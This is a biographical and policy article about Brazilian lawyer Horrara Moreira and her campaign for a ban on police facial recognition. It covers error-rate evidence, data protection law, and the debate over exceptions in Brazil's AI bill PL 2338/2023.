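# Horrara Moreira: Brazilian lawyer and digital rights activist

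## Legal training and the setting in which Moreira's work began

Horrara Moreira is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who works on data protection and police use of facial recognition. Facial recognition software turns a face in an image into measurements and compares them with a database of known faces. Moreira coordinated Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights"), a national campaign for a total ban on the technology in public security, and has served on Rio de Janeiro's municipal data protection council.

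Moreira's work drew notice largely because facial recognition, which it opposed, was spreading so fast. Brazilian public bodies have used the technology since at least 2011, at first mostly in transport. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, found 47 uses in the country's cities between 2011 and 2019. According to *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* (2024), 21 of these were in public transport, mainly to stop fraud with free passes, and 13 were in public security. By December 2023 the monitoring project Panóptico had counted about 200 public security projects, as Brasil de Fato (2023) reported. Nunes, in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a September 2025 presentation, put the total at 442 projects, with 87 million people potentially under watch. The three counts do not cover quite the same thing, but use has clearly grown. Researchers have also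 studied the opposition. *Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?* examines three Brazilian groups that demand a ban, including Moreira's campaign, though it focuses more on the collective effort than on Moreira personally.

The fullest account of Moreira's training is a short, undated profile, *Horrara Moreira*, on the website of Rio2C, a conference in Rio de Janeiro. It lists a bachelor's degree in law from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro and a master's in regulation law, still in progress, at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a private university and research institution. It gives no thesis subject. The profile describes her as a former coordinator of the campaign, so it must have been written after she left that job, but she may well have finished the degree since.

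Moreira also took four shorter courses, which were closer to a campaign organiser's training than a litigator's. She studied advocacy (in Brazilian usage, the organised persuasion of legislators and officials) with Advocacy Hub, where she also worked as an executive assistant, and mobilisation and engagement with Megafone Activism. The Brazilian Institute of Collaborative Practices trained her in collaborative practices, a field concerned with settling disputes by negotiation. Acumen Academy and IDEO.org taught her human-centred design, a method that starts from users' needs.

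It is less clear how Moreira came to digital rights, as no first-person account has surfaced. In her December 2023 interview with Brasil de Fato, she talks about cameras, errors and law, but not about her own route to the subject. In another interview, tied to the international data protection day on 28 January, Brasil de Fato introduces her simply as a lawyer and researcher in the field. She was writing for the campaign by December 2022, but any account of her path before then would be guesswork.

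### Aqualtune Lab and the Rights in Network Coalition

Moreira belongs to Aqualtune Lab, a Black legal collective that studies law, technology and race together. *A experiência das iniciativas Cyberxirê e AqualtuneLab* includes Oliveira's July 2022 interview with one of the collective's founders, the lawyer and activist Santos. The collective has members in several regions of Brazil, and its main aim is to bring race into discussions that usually leave it out: technology in the courts, public and private surveillance, data protection policy, biometric identification and social media. Its members run courses and awareness campaigns and lobby public bodies. In the first half of 2022, a Senate commission of jurists invited some of them to a hearing on how Brazil should regulate artificial intelligence. The collective's name honours Aqualtune, a Kongo princess who fought for freedom after her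 enslavement.

The founder, Santos, lived in the Maré favelas in the north of Rio. She told Oliveira that she had been persecuted because of her activism and that the persecution drew on data about her. She also described an elderly Black pensioner who had lost weight through illness. The social security system no longer recognised the woman's face and cut off her benefit, and she had to go to court to recover it.

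The much larger Rights in Network Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, or CDR) is an alliance of organisations, about 60 in late 2023, that press for public policy on the internet and connect it with other rights. Its members deliberate to reach shared positions. The campaign also grew out of their deliberation, and CDR launched it in June 2022 at the Fórum Internet Brasil, a national meeting on internet policy. Brasil de Fato does not report whether the members vote or seek consensus. Members can then publicly sign a position. In December 2025, several of them joined the campaign in signing Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), a statement on the country's AI bill.

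It is hard to say what Moreira herself thought at the start. When she explained the choice of a ban to Brasil de Fato, she spoke as "we" and gave the coalition's reasons. The group had concluded that Brazil had no safe way to use the technology and that, given the country's history, it would feed mass imprisonment.

They also place the coalition on one side of a debate that was already under way. Souza and Zanatta (2021), in *The Problem of Automated Facial Recognition Technologies in Brazil*, distinguish an "endemic bias" argument, which seeks to correct unjust and possibly racist results, from an "endemic oppression" argument, which holds that the technology makes systematic rights violations easier. Someone who holds only the first view can accept facial recognition once engineers have corrected its results, but that correction would not resolve the second objection.

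### How police facial recognition works

Most people have met facial recognition in a milder form, when they unlock a phone or a government app checks who they are. Fernandes, Mendes and Saraiva (2024) point out in a technical note that the mechanism behind these everyday uses is often hidden. A phone checks whether the face in front of it matches its owner's, and the pensioner's benefit depended on the same kind of check. Police cameras in the street instead compare every passing face with a list of people.

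Moreira explained how facial recognition works in her 2022 guide for lawyers, *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*. She wrote the text, and the guide credits its "collective construction" to the campaign and the Escola de Ativismo, an activist training group. Cameras around a city film everyone who passes, suspect or not. The software finds each face in the picture and maps its features, in practice reducing it to a string of numbers. It then compares those numbers with those for faces in existing databases.

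The system outputs a degree of similarity, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it sends an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more of the wanted people on the list but also flags more strangers who resemble them, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error. After an alert, officers may stop the person whose face triggered it.

For ten days around Carnival in 2019, the state military police, who do the street policing in Brazil, ran a facial recognition pilot in Rio de Janeiro. They used 34 cameras in Copacabana, working with the telecoms company Oi and equipment from Huawei. The software compared faces with records from the civil police and the motor vehicle department and with a database of missing and wanted persons. According to *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil*, the cameras captured 2,993,692 facial images, and the software matched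 2,465 of them to a record, or 0.082 per cent. With three million images, even a system that wrongly matched just one face in ten thousand would raise about 300 false alerts.

The programme later grew to 95 cameras and led to 63 arrests between March and October 2019. So most of the Carnival matches cannot have ended in an arrest, even if several belonged to one person. The police's explanation was that the operator at the monitoring site immediately discarded false positives (alerts that match a person to someone else's record). This explanation would be easier to believe if the later results had been better.

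According to Moreira's guide, police detained 11 people at the Maracanã stadium that year because of the technology, and 7 of them had been wrongly matched. Eleven detentions at one operation are not enough to establish an error rate for the whole system, but they show that the operator's check failed to stop wrong matches from leading to detention.

In Rio in 2019, cameras wrongly identified a woman sitting on a pavement as a convicted murderer, with a reported "chance" of more than 70 per cent. Police took her to the station and released her only after relatives brought her identity document. The murderer was already in prison. Such systems normally produce a similarity score. If the 70 per cent was one, it did not measure the probability that police had the right woman, which also depends on how many strangers walk past the camera.

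The case combines two faults that Moreira distinguishes in remarks to Expresso Carioca for *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*. One is in the biometric comparison, and the other is in the justice system's paperwork, such as warrants that have expired or that the person has already served. A perfect matching program would not fix the second, since it would still find people whom the police no longer had any reason to seek.

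In the same article, Moreira rightly says that training data can skew the software's accuracy, and adds that the training is not transparent. She is less convincing when she says that a machine given more information about Black people may indicate that they commit more crimes, because a face-matching system does not predict crime. Racially unequal results are more likely to come from a higher rate of false matches for Black faces, a watchlist on which Black people are over-represented, and cameras placed mostly where they live.

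Practice also varies between police forces. In Rio, the civil police, who investigate crimes, and the military police each use their own software, with very flexible protocols and no systematic outside control, according to a Brasil de Fato report based on an investigation by the news agency Pública.

Brazilians often confuse facial recognition software with photographic recognition, and the guide opens by distinguishing them. In photographic recognition, police show a victim pictures from an album of suspects, under rules that derive from article 226 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, and the victim tries to identify the perpetrator from memory. Moreira calls the practice a leading cause of wrongful convictions and blames false memories, suggestion by officers, poor training and weak regulation. The guide links to the story of a man whom victims wrongly identified nine times before police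 removed his photo from the album. She argues that software wouldn't solve the problem because it also errs often, so a court would be replacing one unreliable identification with another.

### The gap in the data protection law

Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD, treats biometric data such as facial images as sensitive. Anyone who processes them needs the person's explicit consent or must show that the processing is indispensable for one of seven listed purposes, including fraud prevention and the execution of public policies. Under Article 4, the law's ordinary rules do not apply to processing carried out solely for public security, national defence, state safety or criminal investigation. A specific law is supposed to govern such processing, with proportionate measures, due process and respect for the rights of the people concerned.

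So the rules restrict private companies more than the police. When a private operator of a São Paulo metro line installed cameras to read passengers' emotions for advertisers, the consumer group Idec won an injunction, arguing among other things that nobody had consented. People scanned by police cameras have no equally clear rules to invoke.

The exemption has limits. The Constitution protects privacy and personal data, and article 4 itself provides for the National Data Protection Authority to issue opinions and request impact assessments, which are written studies of the risks a use of data creates. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* infers from this that police need such an assessment whenever they use facial recognition, but calls the authority "remarkably timid" towards public bodies. Meanwhile, a Justice Ministry ordinance of October 2019 lets states spend national public security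 funds on cameras with facial recognition, and sets no transparency or accountability safeguards.

Moreira draws a stronger conclusion from the missing law than the chapter does. She told Brasil de Fato that no legislation authorises the state to use facial recognition and process the resulting data. On that view, the police lack permission and must obtain it. The chapter emphasises that the exemption in practice allows a wide range of illegitimate uses by state bodies. The two readings are compatible because police can lack a proper legal basis and still face little to stop them.

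Congress had not passed the specific law when the chapter was published in March 2024, and no record has been found of it passing since. The AI bill, which also covers police use of facial recognition, is separate.

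## Coordinating the campaign against police facial recognition, 2022 to 2024

The Rights in Network Coalition published open letters in 2019 and 2020 that raised alarm about facial recognition but did not yet demand a ban. Souza and Zanatta, who quote both letters, describe them as statements of concern that pointed towards regulation. In 2021 the two lawyers still saw no organised Brazilian movement for a total ban, though they thought one might form.

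It formed within a year. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *CARTA ABERTA PELO BANIMENTO TOTAL DO USO DAS TECNOLOGIAS DIGITAIS DE RECONHECIMENTO* (2022), an open letter for a total ban, carries the date 8 March 2022, three months before the coalition launched the campaign at the Fórum Internet Brasil. The signatories made five demands:

1. Every level of government should prohibit facial recognition in public security, including systems bought from private firms.
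2. Governments should stop existing projects and help people whose rights the systems violated to seek redress.
3. They should publish impact reports covering spending, stops, arrests, and rates of false positives and false negatives.
4. Companies should refuse to supply such projects, and banks and development agencies should refuse to fund them.
5. Public defenders, prosecutors and the data protection authority should work for the ban, in court if necessary.

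The signatories explicitly asked for a ban, not just a moratorium. They argued that constant surveillance of everyone violates rights even if the software never makes a mistake, so no safeguard can fix the problem. They also said that making the software more accurate on Black or transgender faces would make those groups easier to track.

On the night of 20 June 2022, the coalition's executive secretary, Fabricio Solagna, emailed the letter to the Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence and copied the data protection authority. He wrote that he had been asked to send it but did not say by whom. The Senate's mail system labelled the message as possible spam, but someone with access to the commission's mailbox printed it the next evening.

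About 50 organisations, including Aqualtune Lab, and more than a hundred individuals signed. Moreira's name is not on the list of individuals, and no source found links her to the drafting. The coalition was already demanding a ban before she became its public voice.

### A parallel campaign in the legislatures

The day after Solagna's email, more than 50 legislators began presenting bills to ban facial recognition in public spaces, under the name #SaiDaMinhaCara ("Get Out of My Face"). Coding Rights, a digital rights group, helped organise the effort. According to its *Legislators from all regions of Brazil present bills to ban facial recognition*, the bills covered 12 states and the Federal District and went to federal, state and municipal chambers. Two Rio politicians had filed the first ones in December 2021. Coding Rights calls the effort a cross-party consensus, but it gives the parties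 of only two legislators, and both parties (PSOL and PT) are on the left.

The campaigns overlapped heavily, as Coding Rights and its partners (the consumer group Idec, the security research centre CESeC, and the university laboratory MediaLab-UFRJ with the Lavits network) had all also signed the coalition's letter. They differed mainly in method. #SaiDaMinhaCara recruited politicians to file bills, while Moreira's campaign addressed a wider public. Their targets also differed slightly. A ban in "public spaces" depends on where the camera is, while a ban in "public security" depends on the purpose and so also covers a police laboratory that compares photographs after a crime. Two of the wrongful accusations that Moreira later collected came from such comparisons.

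### What the coordinator did

The dates of Moreira's time as coordinator are unknown. The December 2022 guide for jurists credits her as its writer but gives her no title. Brasil de Fato introduced her as coordinator in December 2023, and the undated Rio2C profile calls her a former coordinator.

In the surviving record, Moreira appears mostly as a writer and spokesperson. The campaign also had a public toolkit of slides that anyone could edit for their own audience, Instagram filters and an online library, described in a short guide for supporters (Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira, 2022). It is unclear who made these or how much of the work Moreira directed.

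*Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?*, based partly on interviews with members of this campaign and two others, #SaiDaMinhaCara and Sem Câmera na Minha Cara, found that the three were in regular contact and concentrated on digital mobilisation. Its main criticism is that many of the people the cameras target are seldom online. Moreira's guide offered a way to help these people through their lawyers. It grew out of exercises at a workshop with other jurists and Rio de Janeiro's public defenders, who represent people unable to afford a lawyer. A defender who knows how a false match arises can challenge one in court, even if the client has never heard of the campaign.

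### The guide for jurists

Moreira's guide focuses on how police facial recognition affects the work of the courts. Her first argument concerns efficiency, which the Brazilian Constitution requires of public administration. She writes that manufacturers donate equipment or lend it under cooperation agreements, and that these arrangements later become contracts worth millions. The systems are expensive and, in her view, do not do what the police bought them for.

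Her second argument is that a match between an old photograph and a new image is weak proof of identity, because faces change with age, alterations to the body and gender transition. Her third argument rests on the presumption of innocence. The guide covers this mostly through cases, but the open letter had already explained the principle that using cameras to check everyone means treating everyone as a suspect.

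The guide lists five cases besides the statistics. One is the woman in Rio whom cameras confused with a convicted murderer already in prison. The others are these:

- In the Federal District in 2019, a facial comparison report linked a 23-year-old man to a bus robbery. At the time of the robbery he was with his mother at a registry office.
- In Salvador in 2020, police looking for robbers stopped a disabled man of 25. His mother said that an officer had approached with a gun to her son's head.
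- In Piauí in 2021, police arrested a 52-year-old bricklayer at home and took him to the Federal District, where an identification institute had mistaken him for a credit card fraudster. They held him for three days.
- In Salvador in 2021, police stopped an administrative assistant at a bus stop after work. He learned that cameras had picked him out in the metro and followed him through 15 stations.

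Moreira points out that all five were Black, brown or otherwise non-white. The five cases were chosen, so they can't establish how often such errors happen, but in most of them the police acted before checking identity. In a later case in Rio, reported by Brasil de Fato, an officer still wanted to take the man to the station after the mistake seemed to have been cleared up, this time over a supposed discrepancy in his taxpayer number.

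### What the error rates measure

Moreira supports the efficiency argument with four figures, which she presents as one pattern of failure. They measure different things.

She writes that only 3.6 per cent of 903 alerts in Bahia in 2019 "generated" arrest warrants, fewer than 34 people. Since the police search for people who already have warrants, she presumably means that about 33 alerts led to an arrest or an executed warrant. The other 870 were not necessarily false matches, because police may fail to reach a person whom the software identified correctly. She also sets this result beside the R$665 million that Bahia spent on facial recognition in 2021. That spending did not fund the 2019 result, since it came two years later and Coding Rights gives the same sum as the cost of expanding the system to more than 70 municipalities.

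The guide gives the error rate for the Maracanã detentions as 63 per cent, though 7 mistakes in 11 detentions is closer to 64. The rate covers only people police had already detained, and a mistaken detention is much more serious than a mistaken alert on a screen.

The 96 per cent figure for Detroit is the weakest of the four, because it is an estimate by the city's police chief and the guide gives no count of searches behind it. The 81 per cent figure for London comes from a University of Essex study. The coalition's 2019 letter, which Souza and Zanatta quote, reports that 8 of the 42 matches were correct, which leaves 34 wrong.

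Even when 80 or 90 per cent of alerts are wrong, as in these figures, the software may misread very few of the faces it scans, because innocent people in a crowd far outnumber wanted ones. For example, 100,000 people might walk past a camera, 20 of them on the wanted list. If the software recognises 90 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly matches one in a thousand of the rest, it sends 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. About 85 per cent of the alerts are then wrong, although the software has misjudged only about 0.1 per cent of the faces.

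If the false match rate falls tenfold, 10 alerts are false and 18 are correct, so 36 per cent are still wrong. A vendor can truthfully advertise 99.9 per cent accuracy even when most of the people its alerts point to are innocent. An officer deciding whether to stop someone, or a judge deciding what an alert proves, needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong. Moreira's figures are useful evidence of that share, but they are poor evidence of the software's quality.

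### If the software were nearly perfect

The guide's closing argument for a ban relies on these failures. Moreira concludes that the technology "in its current state of development" is not worth its cost. That conclusion alone would justify a moratorium until the software improves. She adds that a ban would prevent the state from automating rights violations, and that security policy should start with schools, health, housing and the protection of children. The open letter is firmer than the guide in rejecting the idea that better technology could change the case for a ban.

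Expresso Carioca reported Moreira as saying in an interview that the system would remain inherently racist even with errors close to zero. She gives four reasons across her interviews, but not all of them would hold if the system were almost perfectly accurate.

The first is biased training. If skewed training data make the software misidentify Black people more often, software that hardly ever misidentifies anyone has largely overcome that problem. Moreira's explanation is also imprecise. She says developers must define who is a man, a woman, white or Black and teach the machine those patterns. Software that sorts faces into groups needs such labels, but software that matches individuals can learn without them, from many pictures of the same people. More pictures of Black people in the training data would normally make matching software more accurate on Black faces.

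Expired warrants are a better reason, since perfect software would find the people named in them more reliably than a patrol could.

In her data protection day interview with Brasil de Fato, Moreira said that a network of unmarked cameras can show where a person has been and with whom, and that governments could use it to persecute minorities or political opponents. More accurate facial recognition makes this tracking more dangerous, as the open letter had argued.

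Moreira's last reason is the technology's particular effect on mass incarceration, which she raised with Brasil de Fato. Brazil has the world's third-largest prison population, according to the letter. If policing and sentencing already fall more heavily on Black Brazilians, efficiently finding everyone with a warrant reproduces that inequality even when every match is correct. This is her strongest argument on race, but it is as much about the warrants as the cameras, so someone who trusts the courts' orders will see the same arrests as just.

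Moreira told Brasil de Fato that some countries had banned facial recognition or were about to, but none of her examples was a national ban. She cited a European data protection board's opinion, a United Nations call for a moratorium, and a court ruling against the system in the city of Buenos Aires.

### Newer evidence on accuracy and race

Biased training is still a problem because real systems are not near-perfect. Souza and Zanatta cite tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found more false positives for Asian and African American faces than for white ones across dozens of algorithms. In the crowd of 100,000, doubling the false match rate for one group would double the risk that an innocent member of that group is stopped, even if cameras watched every group equally.

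Better technology has not removed the gap. Nunes told Brazil's Chamber of Deputies in September 2025 that studies from that year still found it. In *Estudo brasileiro examina falhas dos sistemas atuais de reconhecimento facial* (2026), the computer scientist Nina da Hora, who had signed the coalition's open letter, presents a test at the University of Campinas in which three different AI architectures all failed on the same faces. If different designs share the same failures, a police force cannot count on fixing them by changing supplier. But the laboratory test does not measure the error rate of any Brazilian police system, and the police have not published one that would settle the matter.

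The best-known Brazilian figure on race, cited in the coalition's 2019 letter, is that Black people accounted for 90 per cent of the 151 arrests made with facial recognition that year. The figure includes both correct and mistaken arrests, so it supports Moreira's point about imprisonment more than her point about software. Separating the effect of the cameras would also require data on the racial make-up of the warrant list and of the places under watch.

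### Arrests, crime and the police case

Police forces respond to the campaign chiefly by citing arrests, which now far exceed the figures in Moreira's guide. Bahia's security department counted 2,000 wanted people caught in 2026 by 15 October, compared with 2,060 in all of 2025, bringing the total since 2019 to 6,446, according to Pimenta's *RECONHECIMENTO FACIAL AJUDA A PRENDER MAIS DE 6,4 MIL FORAGIDOS NA BAHIA* (2026). The state passed its 2025 total on 5 November, according to Jornal da Mídia's *Reconhecimento facial da Bahia supera em novembro total de prisões de 2025* (2026).

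Other states report similar success. Cândido (2026) reports in *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 2,5 mil pessoas com mandados* that the technology has helped police in Minas Gerais arrest more than 2,500 people since 2025. Jornal Pequeno's *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender 105 pessoas no Maranhão em 2026* (2026) reports 105 arrests in Maranhão from January to October. *Tecnologia de reconhecimento facial da PMMG já levou à prisão de quatro* (2026) describes the system in one Minas Gerais town as a tool for prevention too, but the result it reports is four arrests.

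These are real results, and the guide's figure of "fewer than 34 people" no longer fairly represents what the Bahia system produces. Bahia takes its list from the National Justice Council's national warrant database, so the police can say that they are carrying out judges' orders. But the totals leave out the alerts, the fruitless stops and the wrongful detentions. Arrvest totals and a count of five wrongful stops measure different things, so neither can refute a claim about the other. The impact reports in the open letter's third demand would supply the missing numbers.

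Of the 1,847 facial recognition arrests that Bahia recorded up to 15 September 2026, 870 (47.1 per cent) were for unpaid child support, according to Bahia Notícias' *Reconhecimento facial localiza 870 devedores de pensão alimentícia na Bahia em 2026*. Detention in these cases is a civil measure to force payment, not a criminal penalty. A state official defended the arrests as protecting children who depend on the money. That is a serious reason, but it is different from catching violent criminals, and it shows how easily a system's use can widen once the cameras are in place.

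That drift is hard to control even with rules. INCLO (2025), an international network of civil liberties organisations, holds that police should not use facial recognition at all, but it drew up minimum principles for countries that allow it. The Brazilian campaign's open letter did not offer such a fallback. INCLO's principles would forbid police to identify protesters at peaceful gatherings, or anyone without a direct or indirect evidential link to a crime. On a plain reading, the second rule would exclude the child support cases, which account for nearly half of Bahia's arrests.

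Thallita Lima, who coordinates the Panóptico monitoring project, told Expresso Carioca that street robbery and attacks on life in Salvador had not changed significantly between 2019 and 2022, and that crime rose during the 2019 pilot in Rio. These findings fairly counter the claim that arrests prove safety, but they do not show that the cameras had no effect. Crime might have risen further without them, and the pandemic disrupted ordinary life in the middle of the Salvador period. The Salvador study also ends too early to judge the present system, since about 63 per cent of Bahia's arrests up to mid-October 2026 came in 2025 and 2026.

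The cost is equally unsettled. Citing Panóptico, Moreira told Brasil de Fato that Bahia's spending could have run a major hospital for 32 years and paid for 1,500 ambulances. Dividing the R$665 million by all 6,446 arrests gives roughly R$103,000 per arrest. This is only a rough guide, since some arrests came before the expansion and the R$665 million excludes other spending. The technology was also not the only reason for Bahia's better results. Pimenta reported that the state's security secretary, Marcelo Werner, attributed them partly to 11,000 newly hired police officers, forensic experts and firefighters.

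### The EPIC award

The campaign won international recognition as police use of facial recognition was spreading in Brazil. On 22 May 2024, at the CPDP privacy conference in Brussels, the US privacy group EPIC (2024) gave Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira its International Privacy Champion Award. EPIC praised the campaign's direct work with police and lawmakers, its open letters and its public education, and noted its attention to racism. EPIC's announcement does not mention Moreira, and it is unclear whether she was still coordinator.

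## Taking the ban to Brazil's AI bill, 2023 to 2026

Thirteen days before EPIC gave it the award, the campaign asked the Senate to write a ban into PL 2338/2023, a federal bill to regulate artificial intelligence. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced the bill in 2023. It grew out of the work of the commission of jurists to which the coalition had emailed its open letter a year earlier. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) proposed national rules to protect fundamental rights and make AI systems safe and reliable. A single clause could therefore bind every police force in Brazil, which a state or municipal ban could not.

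Moreira's role is unclear. No statement by her on the bill has surfaced, and the campaign and the coalition signed their submissions to Congress as organisations. Their arguments can't be attributed to her personally, even where they match what she said elsewhere.

### How the bill sorts AI by risk

The bill imposes heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a paper written for deputies, explains the scheme. The bill prohibits uses in the top category, excessive risk, which are so harmful to fundamental rights that their possible benefits cannot outweigh the damage. High-risk uses stay legal, but the companies and public bodies behind them have extra obligations, such as reporting on the system's impact. Other uses carry lighter duties.

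Developers and users assess for themselves which category a system falls into. The text the Senate passed makes this preliminary assessment optional, though it counts as good practice and can bring benefits later. The coalition wants the assessment to be compulsory.

The bill already had a category of prohibited uses, the excessive-risk list, so the campaign only needed Congress to put police facial recognition on it without conditions. The bill's term for the technology is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their bodily features and includes live facial recognition in the street. The bill also covered matters that the LGPD had left to a future law. The Senate's April 2024 draft excluded national defence but set rules for police cameras.

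### The submission of 9 May 2024

Senator Eduardo Gomes was the bill's rapporteur, the member who writes the text a committee votes on. On 24 April 2024 he released a preliminary replacement for Pacheco's bill. The campaign responded on 9 May, together with the coalition and four other groups, most of them concerned with criminal justice.

Gomes's draft prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, and then allowed it in four situations:

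- criminal investigations and trials, with a court order
- searches for crime victims and missing people, and serious threats to life
- crimes in progress
- the recapture of fugitives and the execution of arrest warrants and other court orders

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and the other signatories proposed deleting all four exceptions, which would leave a complete ban. They argued that none of them prevents the cameras from scanning everyone who passes. Even when a judge authorises a search for one suspect, the system has to process the faces of thousands of people who are not suspects. The signatories added that this scanning inhibits people from exercising their rights, whether or not they appear in a database.

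A defender of narrow exceptions could reasonably reply that cameras that look for a missing child in one station for one afternoon, and delete every face that doesn't match, intrude far less than a permanent network. This defence works badly for arrest warrants, because there are always people with outstanding warrants and they could be anywhere. Police who rely on that exception have a reason to run every camera all the time.

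The signatories also warned that the exception for crimes in progress could greatly increase the number of people whose biometric data the state holds. They did not explain why, but the likely reason is that police cannot know in advance who will commit a crime, so they would need a database that covers far more people than a wanted list to identify an unknown offender.

The signatories said Gomes's draft was also weaker than Pacheco's bill, which it replaced. Pacheco's bill had required a federal law to provide for such uses, but the draft dropped this condition and permitted more uses.

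The draft prohibited the "implementation and use" of excessive-risk systems, and the submission's signatories wanted it to ban developing and distributing them too. Otherwise, a company could legally build a system in Brazil that nobody there was allowed to use. The signatories also sought wider protection for children, citing schools in Paraná that used facial recognition to monitor pupils' emotions.

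Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The draft banned only some types, such as those that people could not meaningfully control, and set conditions for the others. The signatories appear to have wanted an unconditional ban. They argued that machines should never make life-and-death decisions, and that any detailed rules belonged in a separate law after more public debate. They also pointed out that the draft was inconsistent because it regulated weapons while excluding national defence from its scope.

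Last, the signatories demanded the return of a list of high-risk uses. Pacheco's bill had included one, but Gomes's draft gave only criteria for regulators to apply later. The signatories wanted the law to name ten uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, health care and border control. They saw the list's removal as an attempt to suspend duties that companies found burdensome. As an example of what could go wrong before regulators applied the criteria, they cited software that calculated Black patients' kidney function differently and kept them at the bottom of transplant lists for years.

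### What the Senate changed

The committee's vote was postponed from July to December 2024. On 28 November, Gomes presented a new version that he said balanced fundamental rights with technological development, Brasil de Fato reported. The Senate passed the bill in December.

Outside policing, the signatories got much of what they had asked for. The Senate's text, as quoted by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, prohibits the development and use of excessive-risk systems, though it doesn't mention distribution. It bans autonomous weapons unconditionally and again includes a list of high-risk uses, although credit scoring is missing. Other groups were also lobbying senators, so these changes can't be credited to the submission alone.

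On police cameras the signatories lost. All four exceptions survived, with small changes:

| Exception | Gomes's draft, April 2024 | Text passed in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigations and trials | Prior court order, reasonable signs that the suspect was involved, no other means of proof, and no minor offences | Same conditions |
| Victims, missing people and threats to life | Refers to article 13-B of the Code of Criminal Procedure | Reference removed |
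| Crimes in progress | Crimes with a maximum term of more than two years of *reclusão*, the stricter form of imprisonment | Crimes punished with any form of custody for more than two years; police must tell a judge immediately |
| Fugitives and court orders | Recapture, arrest warrants and restrictive measures | Same |

Only the first exception requires a judge to approve use of the technology in advance. For crimes in progress, the Senate added a judge's involvement afterward, but it also extended the exception to crimes that carry the milder form of custody.

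The fourth exception matters most in practice because it would keep the main police use of live facial recognition legal. Bahia's system already looks for people with warrants, and the exception would let it continue. The exception sets no minimum offence and is not limited to criminal warrants, so it would apparently also cover Bahia's arrests for unpaid child support.

The text does set general limits on police use, which must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and must respect the guarantee against discrimination and, "where applicable", the LGPD. The public official responsible must review what the software infers. A lawyer could use these limits to challenge a particular stop. But the reference to the LGPD settles little, because how far that law applies to policing is disputed.

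The coalition's most technical objection is that the permitted uses fall into a "normative limbo". The bill exempts them from its ban but does not say what level of risk they carry or which duties apply to them. An employer that screens job applicants with AI might therefore have clearer obligations than a police force that scans a crowd.

The signatories' own proposal of May 2024 had a similar gap. They left biometric identification off their high-risk list because they expected the law to ban it, which was consistent as long as the ban had no exceptions. Once the Senate kept the exceptions, the permitted uses needed to be listed as high-risk, but the proposal had not included that as a fallback.

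### Whether to accept a flawed law

Coalizão Direitos na Rede supported regulating AI. Its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) presented regulation as essential to stop AI from reproducing structural discrimination. In a July 2024 open letter, the coalition called the bill a good guide for regulation but asked for a ban on police facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*. It was harder for the coalition to decide what to do if Congress offered the law without the ban.

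Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation where Moreira has also worked, backed the Senate report despite its setbacks, while the coalition kept asking for a ban without exceptions. These positions are partly compatible, since an organisation can support a bill in one chamber and try to improve it in the next. They differ on how much a bad clause on policing should count against the rest of the law.

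There is a good case for accepting the text. Police already use facial recognition without a specific law, and rejecting the bill would not stop them. The Senate's version would at least require human review and, in some cases, a court order. It would also add protections outside policing, in areas such as employment and health. In 2026, CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, suggested improvements to the text but called the bill an advance that sought to balance rights and innovation.

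The case against the Senate's text is that a weak law can be worse than none for people who want a ban. The coalition says the exceptions would regularise much of current police use. In 2023, Moreira told Brasil de Fato that no legislation authorised the state to use the technology. If Congress passed the Senate's text, police could cite it as authorisation, and opponents could no longer argue in court that there was none.

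Which case is stronger depends on whether the general limits would change what police do. They probably would not change warrant searches much, because the bill accepts such searches in principle. No source records which course Moreira preferred, and her work for the campaign and her post at Data Privacy Brasil are not enough to infer it.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). At a hearing that September, deputies heard the argument that attackers can fool facial recognition with manipulated images, and that a country relying on foreign technology companies gives up some control over its data. These points about security and sovereignty may persuade deputies who are unmoved by the campaign's points about race and imprisonment, but they support using Brazilian-run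 systems as much as they support a ban.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede had sent its own proposals to the Chamber's AI committee in August. It invoked the campaign and asked for a ban "without any exception", but the clause it drafted would prohibit only real-time remote biometric identification for public security in places open to the public. Unlike the ban in the 2022 open letter, the clause would still let a police laboratory compare a crime-scene photograph with a database.

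The coalition also wanted to prohibit two police-related uses that the Senate had classed as high risk. The first was predicting crimes from profiles of individuals. The Senate's text already bans systems meant to assess a person's risk of offending, but its high-risk list allows authorities to use profiles to predict offences, and the two provisions seem hard to reconcile. The second was software meant to recognise emotions, which the coalition would allow only in clinical treatment, with the patient's consent and human supervision. The coalition argued that facial features do not reliably reveal what a person feels.

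The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, wanted looser limits. According to Transparência Brasil, on 26 November 2025 he called the Senate's text "too restrictive" and said that limits on facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security. This objection is weak because the text would still let police use it to search for fugitives, execute warrants and respond to crimes in progress. The objection would be stronger if Ribeiro had identified a legitimate police use that the four exceptions leave out, but he did not do so in his reported remarks.

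The campaign and the coalition replied in December that the exceptions already covered every current use of the technology in policing and criminal prosecution. Their case was largely constitutional. They repeated the open letter's point about the presumption of innocence and added that processing so many people's data exceeds what a prosecution needs. They also cited a 2023 technical note in which, they said, the data protection authority accepted that the LGPD's principles still apply to public security. If so, the gap in that law is smaller than police forces may assume.

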